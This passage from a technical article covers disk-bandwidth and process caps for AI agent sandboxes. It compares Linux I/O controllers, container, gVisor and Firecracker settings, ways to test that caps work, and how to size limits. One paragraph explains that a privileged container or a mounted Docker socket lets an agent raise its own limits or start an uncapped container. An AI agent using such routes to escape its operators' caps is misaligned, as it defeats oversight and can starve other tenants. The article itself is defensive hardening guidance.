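BFQ performed worse than its row suggests, because the researchers had to repeat the test several times after BFQ made the whole system unresponsive. The result for fixed caps is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the caps' values, and different values could have changed the count considerably. Current kernels might also do better, since a database that saves its state to disk depends on metadata updates.

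Meta's production figures are more persuasive about io.cost itself. As a region of hundreds of thousands of servers moved from io.latency to io.cost over two months, failures to fetch software packages for containers fell about tenfold, and failures to clean up old containers within five seconds fell to about a third. These tasks are relevant to agent hosts, which also create and delete containers all day. But the comparison is with io.latency, so the improvement over fixed caps might be smaller or larger.

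### The isol-bench study of five controls

A more independent test came three years later. *Does Linux Provide Performance Isolation for NVMe SSDs?* (Doekemeijer, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of benchmarks called isol-bench and applies it to BFQ, io.max, io.latency, io.cost and MQ-Deadline. MQ-Deadline is a simpler I/O scheduler that can serve groups in order of priority class.

Doekemeijer and colleagues ran the tests on Linux 6.9 with one to seven drives. They used two drive models, the flash-based Samsung 980 Pro and an Intel Optane, which doesn't need flash's garbage collection. Each simulated tenant was one instance of fio, a program that generates disk requests, using direct I/O on a drive with no file system.

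Each control was judged on four criteria drawn from a survey of earlier research. The first is overhead, which covers added latency, processor use and how well throughput grows with more drives. The second is fairness, which means that tenants get the bandwidth they are due even if their requests differ. The third is whether an operator can favour one tenant without leaving the drive underused, and the fourth is whether a favoured tenant gets its bandwidth quickly enough when its work comes in bursts lasting milliseconds.

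| Control | Low overhead | Fairness | Priority against utilisation | Bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-Deadline | no | no | no | no |
| BFQ | no | no | no | no |
| io.max | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| io.latency | yes | no | partly | no |
| io.cost | partly | yes | yes | yes |

They measured fairness with Jain's index, which for n tenants with bandwidths x₁ to xₙ is:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

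The index is 1 when all n tenants get the same bandwidth and 1/n when one tenant gets all of it. If two tenants complete the same number of requests per second, but one sends 4 KiB requests and the other sends 256 KiB requests, the second gets 64 times the bandwidth and the index is 65² ÷ (2 × 4,097) ≈ 0.52. When the researchers mixed 4 KiB and 256 KiB requests, io.max and io.cost both produced fair results. They note that an index of 0.5 can mean a difference of more than 100 MiB per second.

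The good score for io.cost is a little surprising, because io.cost divides the disk's time and this index compares bandwidth. On the older drive in Meta's example, two tenants with equal time and requests of these sizes would differ in bandwidth by a factor of nearly 12. A fast modern drive has a much smaller fixed overhead per request, so equal time probably comes closer to equal bandwidth. On slower disks the two can differ widely, and an operator has to decide whether sandboxes should get equal time or equal bandwidth.

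The two studies also differ on overhead. Heo and colleagues saw no noticeable overhead on a drive that served 750,000 reads per second, while Doekemeijer and colleagues found that io.cost adds overhead once the processors are saturated. Agents that compile code and run tests can easily saturate a host's processors, but they seldom issue hundreds of thousands of disk requests per second while doing so, and the overhead per request is small.

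Doekemeijer and colleagues advise most firmly against using BFQ and MQ-Deadline on NVMe drives, even for operators who care only about isolation. They recommend io.cost instead. Their results don't cover hard disks, where BFQ's overhead matters less.

For agent sandboxes, the most important gap is that the tests used direct I/O on a bare drive, with no file system. Agents' programs mostly use buffered writes and share a journal with their neighbours, so the tests can't show whether io.cost prevents one sandbox's backlog from delaying another's Git commit. The tests also don't cover swap or overlay file systems. The researchers list file systems and caches among the subjects they plan to study next.

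Each simulated tenant is also a single program with a steady pattern, whereas an agent's sandbox may run a package installation, a test suite and a file search at once under one weight. None of the tenants tries to harm the others, so the table shows how well each control divides a disk among cooperative users but gives little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who looks for requests whose load on the disk the model underestimates.

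### Interference below the kernel's controls

All these controls act before a request reaches the drive, but sandboxes can still interfere with one another after that. An NVMe drive accepts requests through many hardware queues, and Linux normally ties each processor core to one of them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2025), who built an experimental storage system called Daredevil, argue that this fixed link prevents the kernel from keeping urgent and bulk requests apart. If a small read enters a queue behind several large ones, its group's weight no longer helps it. io.cost reduces the problem by keeping the queues short, but it doesn't choose which queue a request enters.

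Garbage collection is harder to control from outside the drive. If two sandboxes write to the same flash block and one of them then deletes its files, the drive has to copy the other's data before it can erase the block. The sandbox that deleted its files caused the copying, but the kernel doesn't detect it and so doesn't count it against any sandbox. io.cost detects only that requests have become slower, and then slows the clock for every group.

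Some newer drives support Flexible Data Placement, which lets the host label its writes so that the drive can keep data with different labels in separate blocks. *FDP* (2026) examines how well this separates concurrent writers, including writers that share a label, by running the same workloads on a 3.84 TB drive with the feature on and off. Sandboxes may have to share labels because a host may have more sandboxes than the drive has labels. The tests bypass the kernel's usual storage path, so a sandbox that writes through an ordinary file system would need further support to benefit.

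### Weights together with a ceiling

An operator can use io.cost and io.max on the same disk. The weights divide the disk when it is busy, and the caps limit what any one sandbox can take when it is not. Suppose a disk reads 2,000 MB per second and ten sandboxes make similar requests:

| Active sandboxes | Caps of 200 MB/s | Equal weights | Equal weights and caps of 1,000 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
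| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 200 each | 500 each | 500 each |
| 10 | 200 each | 200 each | 200 each |

With both controls, a lone sandbox runs five times as fast as under the strict cap but leaves half of the disk's bandwidth free for other sandboxes. The caps no longer have to add up to what the disk can deliver, so their exact values matter less. If a cap holds a sandbox below its share, the rest of its budget goes to the others.

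A request must first pass the cap and then have enough budget. The two waits should largely overlap, because the disk's virtual clock keeps running while the cap delays the request. The effect on a sandbox that is short of memory is less clear, because the kernel charges each of its swap writes against the cap and also records it as debt. Doekemeijer and colleagues list combining io.cost and io.max as future work, and their published tests cover each only on its own.

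## Setting the caps in containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

The same value in pids.max or io.max can have very different effects, because the host's kernel sees different things in each kind of sandbox:

| Sandbox | What a process cap on the host counts | Whose requests a bandwidth cap on the host delays |
|---|---|---|
| container | every task of the agent's programs | the agent's programs |
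| gVisor | threads and helper processes of the user-space kernel | the user-space kernel |
| microVM | a few threads of the virtual machine monitor | the virtual machine monitor |

### Container settings and their defaults

Docker and Podman start containers on one machine. Kubernetes runs them across many machines in pods, which are groups of one or more containers. OpenShift is Red Hat's version of Kubernetes.

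| Tool | Process cap | Default | Disk caps | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | `--pids-limit` | none | `--device-read-bps`, `--device-write-bps`, `--device-read-iops`, `--device-write-iops` | none |
| Podman | `--pids-limit` | 2,048 | same options as Docker | none |
| systemd | `TasksMax` | 15% of the host's limit, for each service | `IOReadBandwidthMax`, `IOWriteBandwidthMax`, `IOReadIOPSMax`, `IOWriteIOPSMax` | none |
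| Kubernetes | `podPidsLimit`, set on each machine | none | no built-in setting | – |
| OpenShift | `podPidsLimit` | 4,096 | no built-in setting | – |

According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container can by default use as much of a resource as the host's kernel allows. An operator who wants the caps from the earlier examples has to ask for each one:

```
docker run -d --init --name sandbox-1 \
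  --cgroup-parent sandboxes.slice \
  --pids-limit 512 \
  --device-read-bps /dev/nvme0n1:100mb \
  --device-write-bps /dev/nvme0n1:100mb \
  --device-read-iops /dev/nvme0n1:1000 \
  --device-write-iops /dev/nvme0n1:1000 \
  agent-image
```

The `--init` option adds a first process that reaps orphans, so dead processes don't fill the cap. `--cgroup-parent` puts the container under a shared parent group. Docker's `--ulimit nproc` can't replace `--pids-limit` because it sets RLIMIT_NPROC, which applies per user.

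Two Docker options can let an agent escape its caps. `--privileged` gives the container write access to the control-group files, so an agent could raise its own limits. Some operators mount Docker's control socket in the sandbox so that an agent can build images, but this gives the agent full access to the Docker daemon, which it could use to start a second container with no caps.

Podman limits each container to 2,048 tasks by default on any system that has the process controller, according to its *pids-limit.md*, so an operator who forgets to set a limit is much safer with Podman than with Docker. Podman can also write any cgroup version 2 limit file through `--cgroup-conf`. For example, `--cgroup-conf=memory.swap.max=0` stops a sandbox from swapping.

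Both tools can run without root privileges, but they can use only the controllers that systemd has delegated to the user. By default these include the process controller but not the disk controller. A user in the forum thread *Rootless Docker resource limit reset after each reboot and needs daemon reload* had set up delegation but still got warnings after every reboot that io.max was unavailable. The limits worked again only after the user reloaded systemd and restarted Docker.

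### systemd and the shared parent

On most current distributions, Docker and Podman ask systemd to create their control groups. They do this through runc or a similar low-level program, and runc's *systemd.md* shows that it passes pids.max on to systemd as `TasksMax`. A slice, systemd's name for a group that holds other groups, can serve as the parent of all the sandboxes:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/sandboxes.slice
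[Slice]
TasksMax=24000
IOReadBandwidthMax=/dev/nvme0n1 400M
IOWriteBandwidthMax=/dev/nvme0n1 400M
```

The units differ slightly between the tools. Docker reads "100mb" as 104,857,600 bytes, while systemd reads "100M" as 100,000,000.

systemd's default of 15% refers to the smallest of the host-wide limits on tasks. If that is 32,768, each service may hold 4,915 tasks. On the host with 64 GiB of RAM described earlier, where the kernel allows about 524,000 tasks, the default is about 78,600, which is too high to keep the machine usable. This default may also apply to a container for which Docker sets no cap, so the operator should read the value in pids.max on the host and not assume that it is "max".

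### Kubernetes and disk bandwidth

Kubernetes caps the number of processes in each pod with `podPidsLimit`, a setting of the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs on each machine. Every pod on a machine gets the same cap, so an operator who wants a low cap for agents and a high one for databases has to run them on separate machines.

Kubernetes' *KEP-6063*, an enhancement proposal, would let each pod set its own PID limit in `spec.resources.limits.pids`. If the machine also had a limit, the lower one would apply, so a pod could only tighten the administrator's cap. The proposal covers only version 2 of control groups, and all containers in a pod would share one limit. OpenShift's older default was 1,024 tasks per pod. According to *rosa configuring pid limits*, it rose to 4,096 in version 4.11.

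Kubernetes does not yet have a built-in disk bandwidth limit for pods. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practice for throttling block storage devices*, updated in March 2026, describes such limits as an addition to open-source Kubernetes. Kubernetes' *KEP-2837* proposes resource settings for whole pods, but only for processor time, memory and huge pages (large memory blocks). The kernel and the container runtimes underneath can already apply disk bandwidth caps, but Kubernetes' own interface has no setting for them.

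Administrators can get around it in two ways. The first uses the runtime, containerd or CRI-O, which starts containers for Kubernetes. In StackGres' *I/O Isolation*, a guide for a database platform, the administrator defines classes of disk limits in the runtime, and an annotation on each pod selects one. The runtime then writes the limits to io.max. The guide also has each machine advertise its disk capacity as a countable resource, so that Kubernetes doesn't place too many capped pods on one disk.

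The second way is to attach the limits to storage volumes. LINBIT's *Applying Per-Volume I/O Quality of Service Limits with LINSTOR in Kubernetes* describes a plugin that runs on each machine and writes io.max for the volumes a container uses. Piraeus' *volume qos*, which documents the same settings, warns that the limits apply to each container separately, so two containers that share a volume can each use the full limit. A package manager or compiler run by an agent also often writes to the container's own file system or /tmp. These are usually on the machine's disk and not on a volume, so volume limits don't cap those writes.

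### gVisor's tasks and the host's threads

gVisor runs each sandbox on a user-space kernel called the Sentry. When a program in the sandbox calls fork, the Sentry creates a task in its own tables. It backs the task with a goroutine, a lightweight thread that the Go language's runtime schedules onto a smaller number of real threads. A control group on the host can't count goroutines. It counts the Sentry's real threads and its helper processes.

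The relation between the sandbox's count and the host's depends on how gVisor runs the sandbox's code. Its default method, Systrap, keeps a host process for each address space in the sandbox. A fork bomb therefore raises the host's count too, though not necessarily at the same rate, while a program with a thousand threads may add only a few to it. A second method uses the processor's virtualization features and a limited set of virtual CPUs, so the host's count rises much less.

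A cap of 512 on the host therefore does not limit a gVisor sandbox to 512 tasks. The Sentry has its own limit of 65,536 tasks, which does little to keep a sandbox usable. The host's cap still protects other sandboxes, but reaching it can do more damage than in an ordinary container, where one command would receive EAGAIN. If the host kernel refuses the Sentry a new thread, the Go runtime ends the whole Sentry process, and the agent may lose its sandbox and all work in progress.

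Operators can keep using their normal container settings. runsc, the program that starts gVisor containers, creates the control groups and sets the limits itself. According to gVisor's *Systemd cgroup driver*, runsc leaves this to systemd instead if the host has systemd 244 or later and version 2 of control groups.

Disk caps work much as they do for a container, because the Sentry's requests come from the sandbox's group on the host. gVisor normally keeps changes to the container's root file system in a single file on the host, and the host's kernel writes them to disk later. The cap therefore acts late on these changes, as it does on other buffered writes.

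### MicroVMs and the guest's process table

A microVM's kernel, called the guest kernel, has its own process table. Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that many sandbox services use, runs each microVM as one host process with one thread for its control interface, one for the virtual devices and one for each virtual CPU. A microVM with two virtual CPUs therefore counts as four tasks on the host, whether the guest is running 40 processes or 4,000.

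A fork bomb fills the guest's table and leaves the host's alone. It also can't use more than two processors' worth of time for its copies. The guest is much smaller than the host, however, so it fails sooner. By the kernel's usual rule, which reserves an eighth of memory for tasks, a guest with 512 MiB can hold:

(512 MiB ÷ 8) ÷ 16 KiB = 4,096 tasks

It may run out of memory even before that. Either way, the agent loses its sandbox although the host is healthy.

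A process cap on the host can't prevent this, so the operator has to set one in the guest, with the agent's commands in one control group and the program that receives tool calls in another. An agent with root access in the guest could remove the cap, but it would harm only its own microVM. Clean-up is simpler than in a container, because killing the one Firecracker process on the host ends every process in the guest.

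A host process cap of a few dozen tasks is still worth setting in case hostile code breaks out of the guest into the monitor. Firecracker's launcher, the jailer, can place the Firecracker process in a control group and set limits such as pids.max and io.max before it starts.

Disk requests pass through two kernels. A program in the guest writes to the guest's page cache, the guest kernel later sends a request to the virtual disk, and the monitor carries it out on a host file or device. The host kernel receives only the monitor's request. Firecracker normally uses the host's page cache too, so data can wait in both caches before io.max applies.

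A disk cap on the host can also stall a microVM's network, because with Firecracker's default settings the same thread handles both disk and network requests. If io.max delays a read by two seconds, a download in the same microVM may stall for two seconds too. Firecracker's own disk limiter avoids this by leaving excess requests in the virtual disk's queue, so the thread can continue with other work.

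### Firecracker's disk limiter

The limiter uses token buckets. Each virtual disk can have one bucket for bandwidth, in which a token stands for a byte, and one for operations, in which a token stands for a request. A request goes ahead only if both buckets have enough tokens. The operator sets three numbers for each bucket:

- `size`, the most tokens it can hold
- `refill_time`, the milliseconds an empty bucket takes to fill up
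- `one_time_burst`, an extra supply that the limiter uses first and never replaces

The long-run rate is size divided by refill time. This configuration allows 100 MiB per second, with an initial burst of 1 GiB:

```
"rate_limiter": {
  "bandwidth": {
    "size": 104857600,
    "refill_time": 1000,
    "one_time_burst": 1073741824
  }
}
```

Suppose a new sandbox unpacks 1,500 MiB of compilers and libraries, and the host's disk can write 1,000 MiB per second. The burst covers the first 1,024 MiB, and the bucket, which starts full, covers another 100. The sandbox writes these 1,124 MiB at the disk's full speed, in about 1.1 seconds. The other 376 MiB take about 3.8 seconds at the capped rate of 100 MiB per second. The whole job takes about 5 seconds, compared with about 14 without the burst. The limiter then holds the sandbox to the capped rate for as long as it runs.

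An idle sandbox accumulates at most one full bucket, so after an hour's pause it can move 100 MiB at once. At the same rate, io.max would allow only about 10 MiB at a time. An operator who wants smoother traffic can set a 10 MiB bucket with a refill time of 100 milliseconds, which gives the same average rate.

Unlike io.max, the limiter uses one bucket for reads and writes, so the example allows 100 MiB per second for both combined. It also differs from io.max in using up tokens for reads that the host serves from memory without using the disk.

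A bandwidth burst may not help if the operations bucket has no burst of its own. If unpacking produces 64 KiB requests, 1 GiB takes 16,384 of them, which would need about 16 seconds at a limit of 1,000 per second. A one-time burst of 20,000 operations would cover them all.

Bursts also add up across sandboxes. If an operator starts 50 microVMs together, they can write 50 GiB before the main part of the limit takes effect, and this would keep the same disk busy for about 51 seconds. A bandwidth cap on the parent group on the host is still useful for limiting their combined write rate.

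### Sandlock and other sandboxes without control groups

Developers often run agents on their own computers, where they may not want to use root privileges or wait for a container to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for this situation that needs neither root nor control groups. It adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. On the test machine, a trivial command took about 44 times as long to run with Docker as with Sandlock.

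Sandlock limits the number of processes by intercepting system calls. When a program calls fork or one of its variants, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox. The supervisor compares its count of processes with the limit and either lets the call continue or returns the error EAGAIN. In Wang and Zheng's test with a limit of four, calls that would have exceeded it failed with EAGAIN.

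Sandlock's supervisor doesn't count threads, so a limit of 100 processes is much looser than a cap of 100 that includes threads. One process can still start thousands of threads, and each counts toward the host's task limit. Sandlock also limits memory, processor time and open files, but not disk bandwidth.

Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for code that is buggy but not hostile. They write that control groups "remain stronger" against hostile code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory through unusual system calls, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine. This seems right, and they concede it despite their interest in the alternative. The kernel checks a process cap inside the routine that creates every task, whereas an interceptor has to recognise each route to that routine in advance.

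Many local agent sandboxes set no resource limits of their own. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that controls which files and other processes a program can see but has no options for limiting the number of processes or disk traffic. OpenAI's Codex has relied on Landlock and seccomp, kernel features that restrict what a program may do but don't cap its resource use. An agent in a sandbox that uses only these mechanisms has the same limits as the user's own session.

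ai-jail, which wraps coding agents in Bubblewrap, adds a per-user process limit of 4,096, or 1,024 in a stricter mode for untrusted work. The sandboxed program can't raise it again. A comment in the source explains that the tool must apply the limit inside the sandbox, because outside it the user's other programs, such as a browser, can use up the count and stop the sandbox from starting. The process limit exists only in the Linux version. A Mac user with ai-jail would have had no such protection against the fork bomb in the litellm incident.

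OpenSandbox, a platform that runs agent sandboxes on Docker or Kubernetes, suggests a limit of 512 processes in its production settings to guard against fork bombs. The setting is in the Docker part of the configuration, so Kubernetes operators should also check the machine's `podPidsLimit`. OpenSandbox's guide to resource limits has no setting for disk bandwidth.

On a Linux machine with systemd, a user can add a process cap to any of these tools without root:

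```
systemd-run --user --scope -p TasksMax=512 agent-command
```

### Caps that change after the sandbox starts

One remedy for a long queue of delayed writes is to raise the bandwidth cap, but Docker may not be able to do this on a running container. The update interface accepts new disk caps and reports success but leaves io.max unchanged, according to a bug report from Moby, Docker's open-source project, titled *ContainerUpdate silently ignores BlkioDeviceReadBps, BlkioDeviceWriteBps, BlkioDeviceReadIOps, BlkioDeviceWriteIOps, and BlkioWeightDevice* (2026). The source code of version 28.5.2 confirms this, as Docker's *update_linux.go* passes on a new process cap and a new disk weight but drops the per-disk caps.

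Writing to io.max directly works at first, but systemd may later overwrite the value. systemd keeps its own record of each group's limits and can reapply it when it reloads its configuration. *cgroup settings and systemd daemon-reload conflict* (Shirokovskiy, 2018) reports that a reload reset virtual machines' processor limits and that disk settings had the same problem. Red Hat's *Docker's PIDs limit (i.e. "docker run --pids-limit...") value lost* describes a case on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 in which enabling an unrelated mail service changed a container's process cap from 111 to "max".

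Those systems are old, but the fault has not entirely gone away. In the forum thread *Systemctl daemon-reload reset docker container cgroup*, a user found that a reload changed a container's swap limit from 0 to "max", and another user, rimelek, reproduced it with Docker 28.5.2. The thread doesn't cover pids.max or io.max. A safer way to change a limit on a running container is to go through systemd, so that its record matches the file:

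```
systemctl set-property --runtime docker-<id>.scope \
  "IOWriteBandwidthMax=/dev/nvme0n1 200M"
```

### Testing that a cap works

A limit can appear in a sandbox's settings without having any effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in AOS-Bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents a stream of tasks to manage on one shared machine. Each container was assigned four processors and 8 GiB of memory, and its control-group data showed the same memory limit. But memory samples exceeded 8 GiB in 12 of the 75 trials with heavy workloads, because nothing enforced the limit.

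Zhu and colleagues noticed such overruns and gave no credit for tasks that an agent finished after one. They don't explain what caused the overruns. The containers ran on gVisor, so the most likely explanation is that the recorded figure came from the Sentry's imitation of the control-group files, while the real group on the host had a higher limit or none. Operators should therefore read limit files on the host, not inside the sandbox.

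Missing error reports are no proof either. The AOS-Bench containers had no usable counters for memory kills, so a count of zero did not show that none had occurred. Zhu and colleagues also searched the agents' logs and found possible signs of running out of processes or open files in 47 of 390 trials. They caution that the text could equally come from a problem the agent had solved or from its own reasoning.

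The only reliable check is to exceed the limit on purpose, in a disposable sandbox and by a small amount. A real fork bomb would be a poor test, since it takes down the host if the cap is missing. This command tries to start 600 harmless processes that end after 30 seconds:

```
docker exec sandbox-1 sh -c 'for i in $(seq 600); do sleep 30 & done; wait'
```

With a cap of 512, the shell should soon report that it can't fork. On the host, pids.current should stop at 512, and the "max" count in pids.events should rise. Without a cap, the host will have 600 sleeping processes for half a minute. In a microVM, the host's count won't change, so the operator has to check the guest's cgroup. In gVisor, the host's count may settle at a very different number.

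The timed direct reads and synced writes from the earlier sections can test disk caps in any of these sandboxes. The test should run on the file system the agent will use. In *I/O limits for ZFS*, a forum thread about Linux containers, a user's test writes on ZFS ran at full speed despite the disk limits in the container's configuration.

Testing Firecracker's limiter requires a file larger than the initial burst. Under the example settings, a new sandbox would write 500 MiB in half a second, as though it had no cap. A 2 GiB file should take about ten seconds, because the last 924 MiB is limited to 100 MiB per second.

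Many of these faults appeared after installation, so a single test at installation isn't enough. The tests take less than a minute and can run automatically in a fresh sandbox after each reboot, systemd reload, or update of the kernel or container tool.

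## Choosing limits that leave legitimate work alone

When a cap is too low, ordinary commands fail or time out, and the agent may spend the rest of its session trying to fix code that already works. To avoid this, an operator needs to know how many tasks and how much disk traffic normal work requires. Published measurements provide only some of this information.

### What studies of agent workloads have measured

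Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash in 111. Each run had its own Podman container on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

Running tests took the most shell time, 73.3% with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. Demand came in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, so a limit based on the average would have killed the run. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent found a different solution each time, so a single trial run is a poor basis for a limit.

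The agent also ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks. The container images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB, so even starting a sandbox can cause a lot of disk traffic if the host has to download and unpack the image first.

Zheng and colleagues sampled processor and memory use once a second, but not task counts or disk traffic. They set no resource limits, though Podman's default process cap of 2,048 may still have applied. If it did, their runs are weak evidence that 2,048 tasks are enough for this kind of work.

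Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, do report disk traffic. DSec is the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. In one experiment, they started 8,192 containers across ten machines, or about 819 per machine, and measured how much each machine wrote:

| Source of the images | Written per machine | Per container | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
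| already on the machine | about 600 GB | 0.7 GB | about 35 minutes |
| loaded piece by piece as needed | about 700 GB | 0.9 GB | about 35 minutes |
| downloaded and unpacked first | over 1,600 GB | 2 GB | over 60 minutes |

In the first row, each container wrote an average of 0.35 MB per second over the 35 minutes. A cap near that figure would make even a small package installation very slow. The operator needs to know a single sandbox's peak write speed, which totals for a whole machine can't show.

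*AgBench* (2026), a set of benchmarks for agents on personal devices, uses a more suitable method. It records each container's running total of bytes read and written.

None of these figures covers task counts, so the operator has to collect them. This is easy, because pids.peak doesn't miss short bursts. Disk traffic has no equivalent file, so it needs frequent sampling:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/sandboxes/sandbox-1
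while sleep 1; do date +%s; grep '^259:0' io.stat; done > /tmp/sandbox-1.io
cat pids.peak        # in another shell, after the run
```

With bursts this short, the interval matters. A one-second burst of 1,000 MB looks like 100 MB per second in a ten-second average.

### How ordinary commands reach hundreds of tasks

A parallel build is the most familiar case. Each job may need a shell, a compiler driver and the compiler proper, so 24 jobs can come to about 72 tasks. In the build tool make, the `-j` option sets the number of parallel jobs. If the agent passes `-j` without a number, make starts as many jobs as the project allows, and a correct build of a large project can look much like a fork bomb.

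A single browser can also easily create more than a hundred tasks, because modern browsers use separate processes for the network, graphics and each site, and every process has many threads. An agent may start a browser without a visible window to test a web page.

The least obvious source of threads is a numerical library that starts one per processor core. Many such libraries count the visible cores. In a container with a quota of four processors on a 24-core host, all 24 cores are usually still visible, because the quota only limits processor time.

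Suppose a test runner starts 16 workers and each worker loads such a library:

16 workers × 24 threads = 384 tasks

A process cap of 256 breaks this test run, although the code is fine. About ten workers get all their threads, the next gets a few, and the rest can't start properly. Which tests fail depends on which workers started first, so different tests can fail on each run, and the test suite looks unreliable to the agent. A cap of 512 would be enough for the tests, but perhaps not for the tests and a browser together.

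The number of tasks grows with the host's core count. Huang and colleagues tested containers in virtual machines with 192 hardware threads, where the same 16 workers would need 3,072 tasks, more than Podman's default allows. If the test runner also starts one worker per core, the total is the square of the core count, which is 576 on a 24-core host and 36,864 on a 192-core host. A cap that an operator chose on a laptop may therefore be too low on a server, even with the same image and tests.

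It is often better to reduce the number of threads than to raise the cap. *Substrate-Aware AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed several common numerical libraries at one thread each through environment variables. An operator can do the same when creating a container:

```
docker run -e OMP_NUM_THREADS=1 -e OPENBLAS_NUM_THREADS=1 \
  -e MKL_NUM_THREADS=1 -e NUMEXPR_NUM_THREADS=1 ...
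```

The 16 workers then need about 16 tasks. The tests may also run faster, since 384 threads no longer compete for four processors' worth of time, but a single large calculation can use only one core. Setting the variables to 4, the size of the quota, is a reasonable compromise and brings the total to about 64 tasks. Alternatively, Docker's `--cpuset-cpus` option ties the container to particular cores, and most libraries then count only those.

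### Published process caps

Existing configurations are a starting point, but their values differ by a factor of 32. The lowest comes from a university example for grading student programs.

| Configuration | Process cap | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| university grading example | 128 | one student's program |
| OpenSandbox, production settings | 512 | one sandbox |
| ai-jail, strict mode | 1,024 | one user ID |
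| OpenShift, before version 4.11 | 1,024 | one pod |
| Podman, default | 2,048 | one container |
| ai-jail, normal mode | 4,096 | one user ID |
| OpenShift, since version 4.11 | 4,096 | one pod |

The grading cap suits a program whose size the instructor knows in advance. An agent that may install a browser or build a compiler needs a much higher one. OpenShift quadrupled its default from 1,024, presumably because that was too low for some ordinary workloads.

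A generous cap does little harm. Raising it from 512 to 2,048 gives a fork bomb two more doublings, and the kernel stacks of 2,048 tasks take only 32 MiB at 16 KiB each. The cap on the parent group still protects the host. For a sandbox that runs test suites, a cap between 1,024 and 2,048 seems a sensible default until the operator has measurements. An operator who chooses 512 would be wise to limit library threads as well.

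On very dense hosts, the kernel-wide limit on process numbers also matters. Huang and colleagues have seen up to 3,200 containers running stably on one machine. If they all shared one kernel with the old limit of 32,768 process numbers, each container could hold only about ten tasks. An agent framework built on Node.js can use roughly that many threads before its first tool call. DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines, so several kernels may share the load. An operator who puts thousands of sandboxes on one kernel, however, should raise pid_max before adjusting individual caps.

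### Dividing the disk's bandwidth

The starting point for bandwidth is a simple rule from Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, a system for training coding agents without containers. The combined demand of everything that uses the disk at one time must not exceed the disk's bandwidth:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_C ≤ B

Here C is the number of concurrent jobs, b is the average throughput of each, and B is the bandwidth, which the paper sets at 2,000 MB per second. The paper uses the rule to limit how many environments its system unpacks at once. It does not cap individual sandboxes, but the same calculation applies to such caps.

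If 64 sandboxes share that disk, the safest cap is an equal share:

2,000 MB/s ÷ 64 ≈ 31 MB/s

In the container images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs used only 6% of the data in a 6.0 GB Python image and 9.2% in a 12.1 GB Java image. Reading that data from disk at 31 MB per second would take about 12 and 36 seconds, respectively. If the framework stops tool calls after 30 seconds, the first Java command could time out before it does any work.

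Most sandboxes are idle most of the time, because the agent is waiting for its model. Suppose each of the 64 uses the disk 30% of the time, independently of the others. The average number in use at once is 64 × 0.3 = 19.2, and the standard deviation is:

√(64 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.7

Three standard deviations above the average is about 30 active sandboxes, a number exceeded only about 0.15% of the time under these assumptions. Dividing the 2,000 MB per second among 30 sandboxes allows a cap of about 66 MB per second each, more than twice the equal share.

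The result depends on the 30%, and there is some evidence for a figure of that size. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time with Haiku and 35.8% with GLM. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe a service that Amazon uses to train agents. In the traces they sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, which leaves 9% to 26% for everything else. The table shows what these fractions would mean for 64 sandboxes on the same disk:

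| Share of time active | Average number active | Three standard deviations above | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6 | 13 | 158 MB/s |
| 26% | 17 | 27 | 73 MB/s |
| 30% | 19 | 30 | 66 MB/s |
| 36% | 23 | 35 | 57 MB/s |
| 100% | 64 | 64 | 31 MB/s |

Tool-call time only approximates disk time. Many calls barely use the disk, which would justify a higher cap, but writeback can continue after a call ends, adding disk time that tool-call time leaves out. The operator can instead use the io.stat samples to measure the share of seconds in which a sandbox moves a significant amount of data.

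The gain from this method is also larger when there are more sandboxes, because chance variations cancel out better in a large group. With only eight sandboxes, three standard deviations above the average is 6.3, so the cap rises by about a quarter, from 250 to about 318 MB per second.

In practice, B should be the speed the disk can sustain under a mixed load, which may be far below the figure in its specifications. The operator should set aside part of B for the host's own services, and the sum has to include both read and write caps. The same calculation works for requests per second.

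### Synchronised starts

The calculation fails when sandboxes become active together, as they often do when agent workloads start. Yan and colleagues saw one training run start 64 trajectories (complete attempts at a task) within a second. When two runs began together, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8.

Those sandboxes ran on a large cluster. If 64 of them started on one host and all used the disk at once, a cap of 66 MB per second on each would allow a total of 4,224 MB per second, more than twice what the disk can deliver. In one test by Yan and colleagues, Kubernetes' default scheduling put 65 of 1,000 new sandboxes on a single machine, although 375 machines were available. When they configured the scheduler to spread the sandboxes out, no machine received more than three.

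After the start, it may be fair to assume that sandboxes' disk bursts are independent. In *Venus RL*, a paper on another training system, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 0.5% of the sandboxes on a machine had bursts of memory use in the same short interval. They attribute these bursts mainly to agents installing packages, which also writes to disk. This suggests that disk bursts seldom coincide either, but the researchers didn't measure disk traffic.

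A cap of 2,000 MB per second on the parent group keeps the sandboxes within the disk's limit during a synchronised start, but doesn't make the start faster. If each of the 64 sandboxes has to unpack 1 GB, the disk needs 32 seconds for all of them, and when they run together, they all finish near the end of that time.

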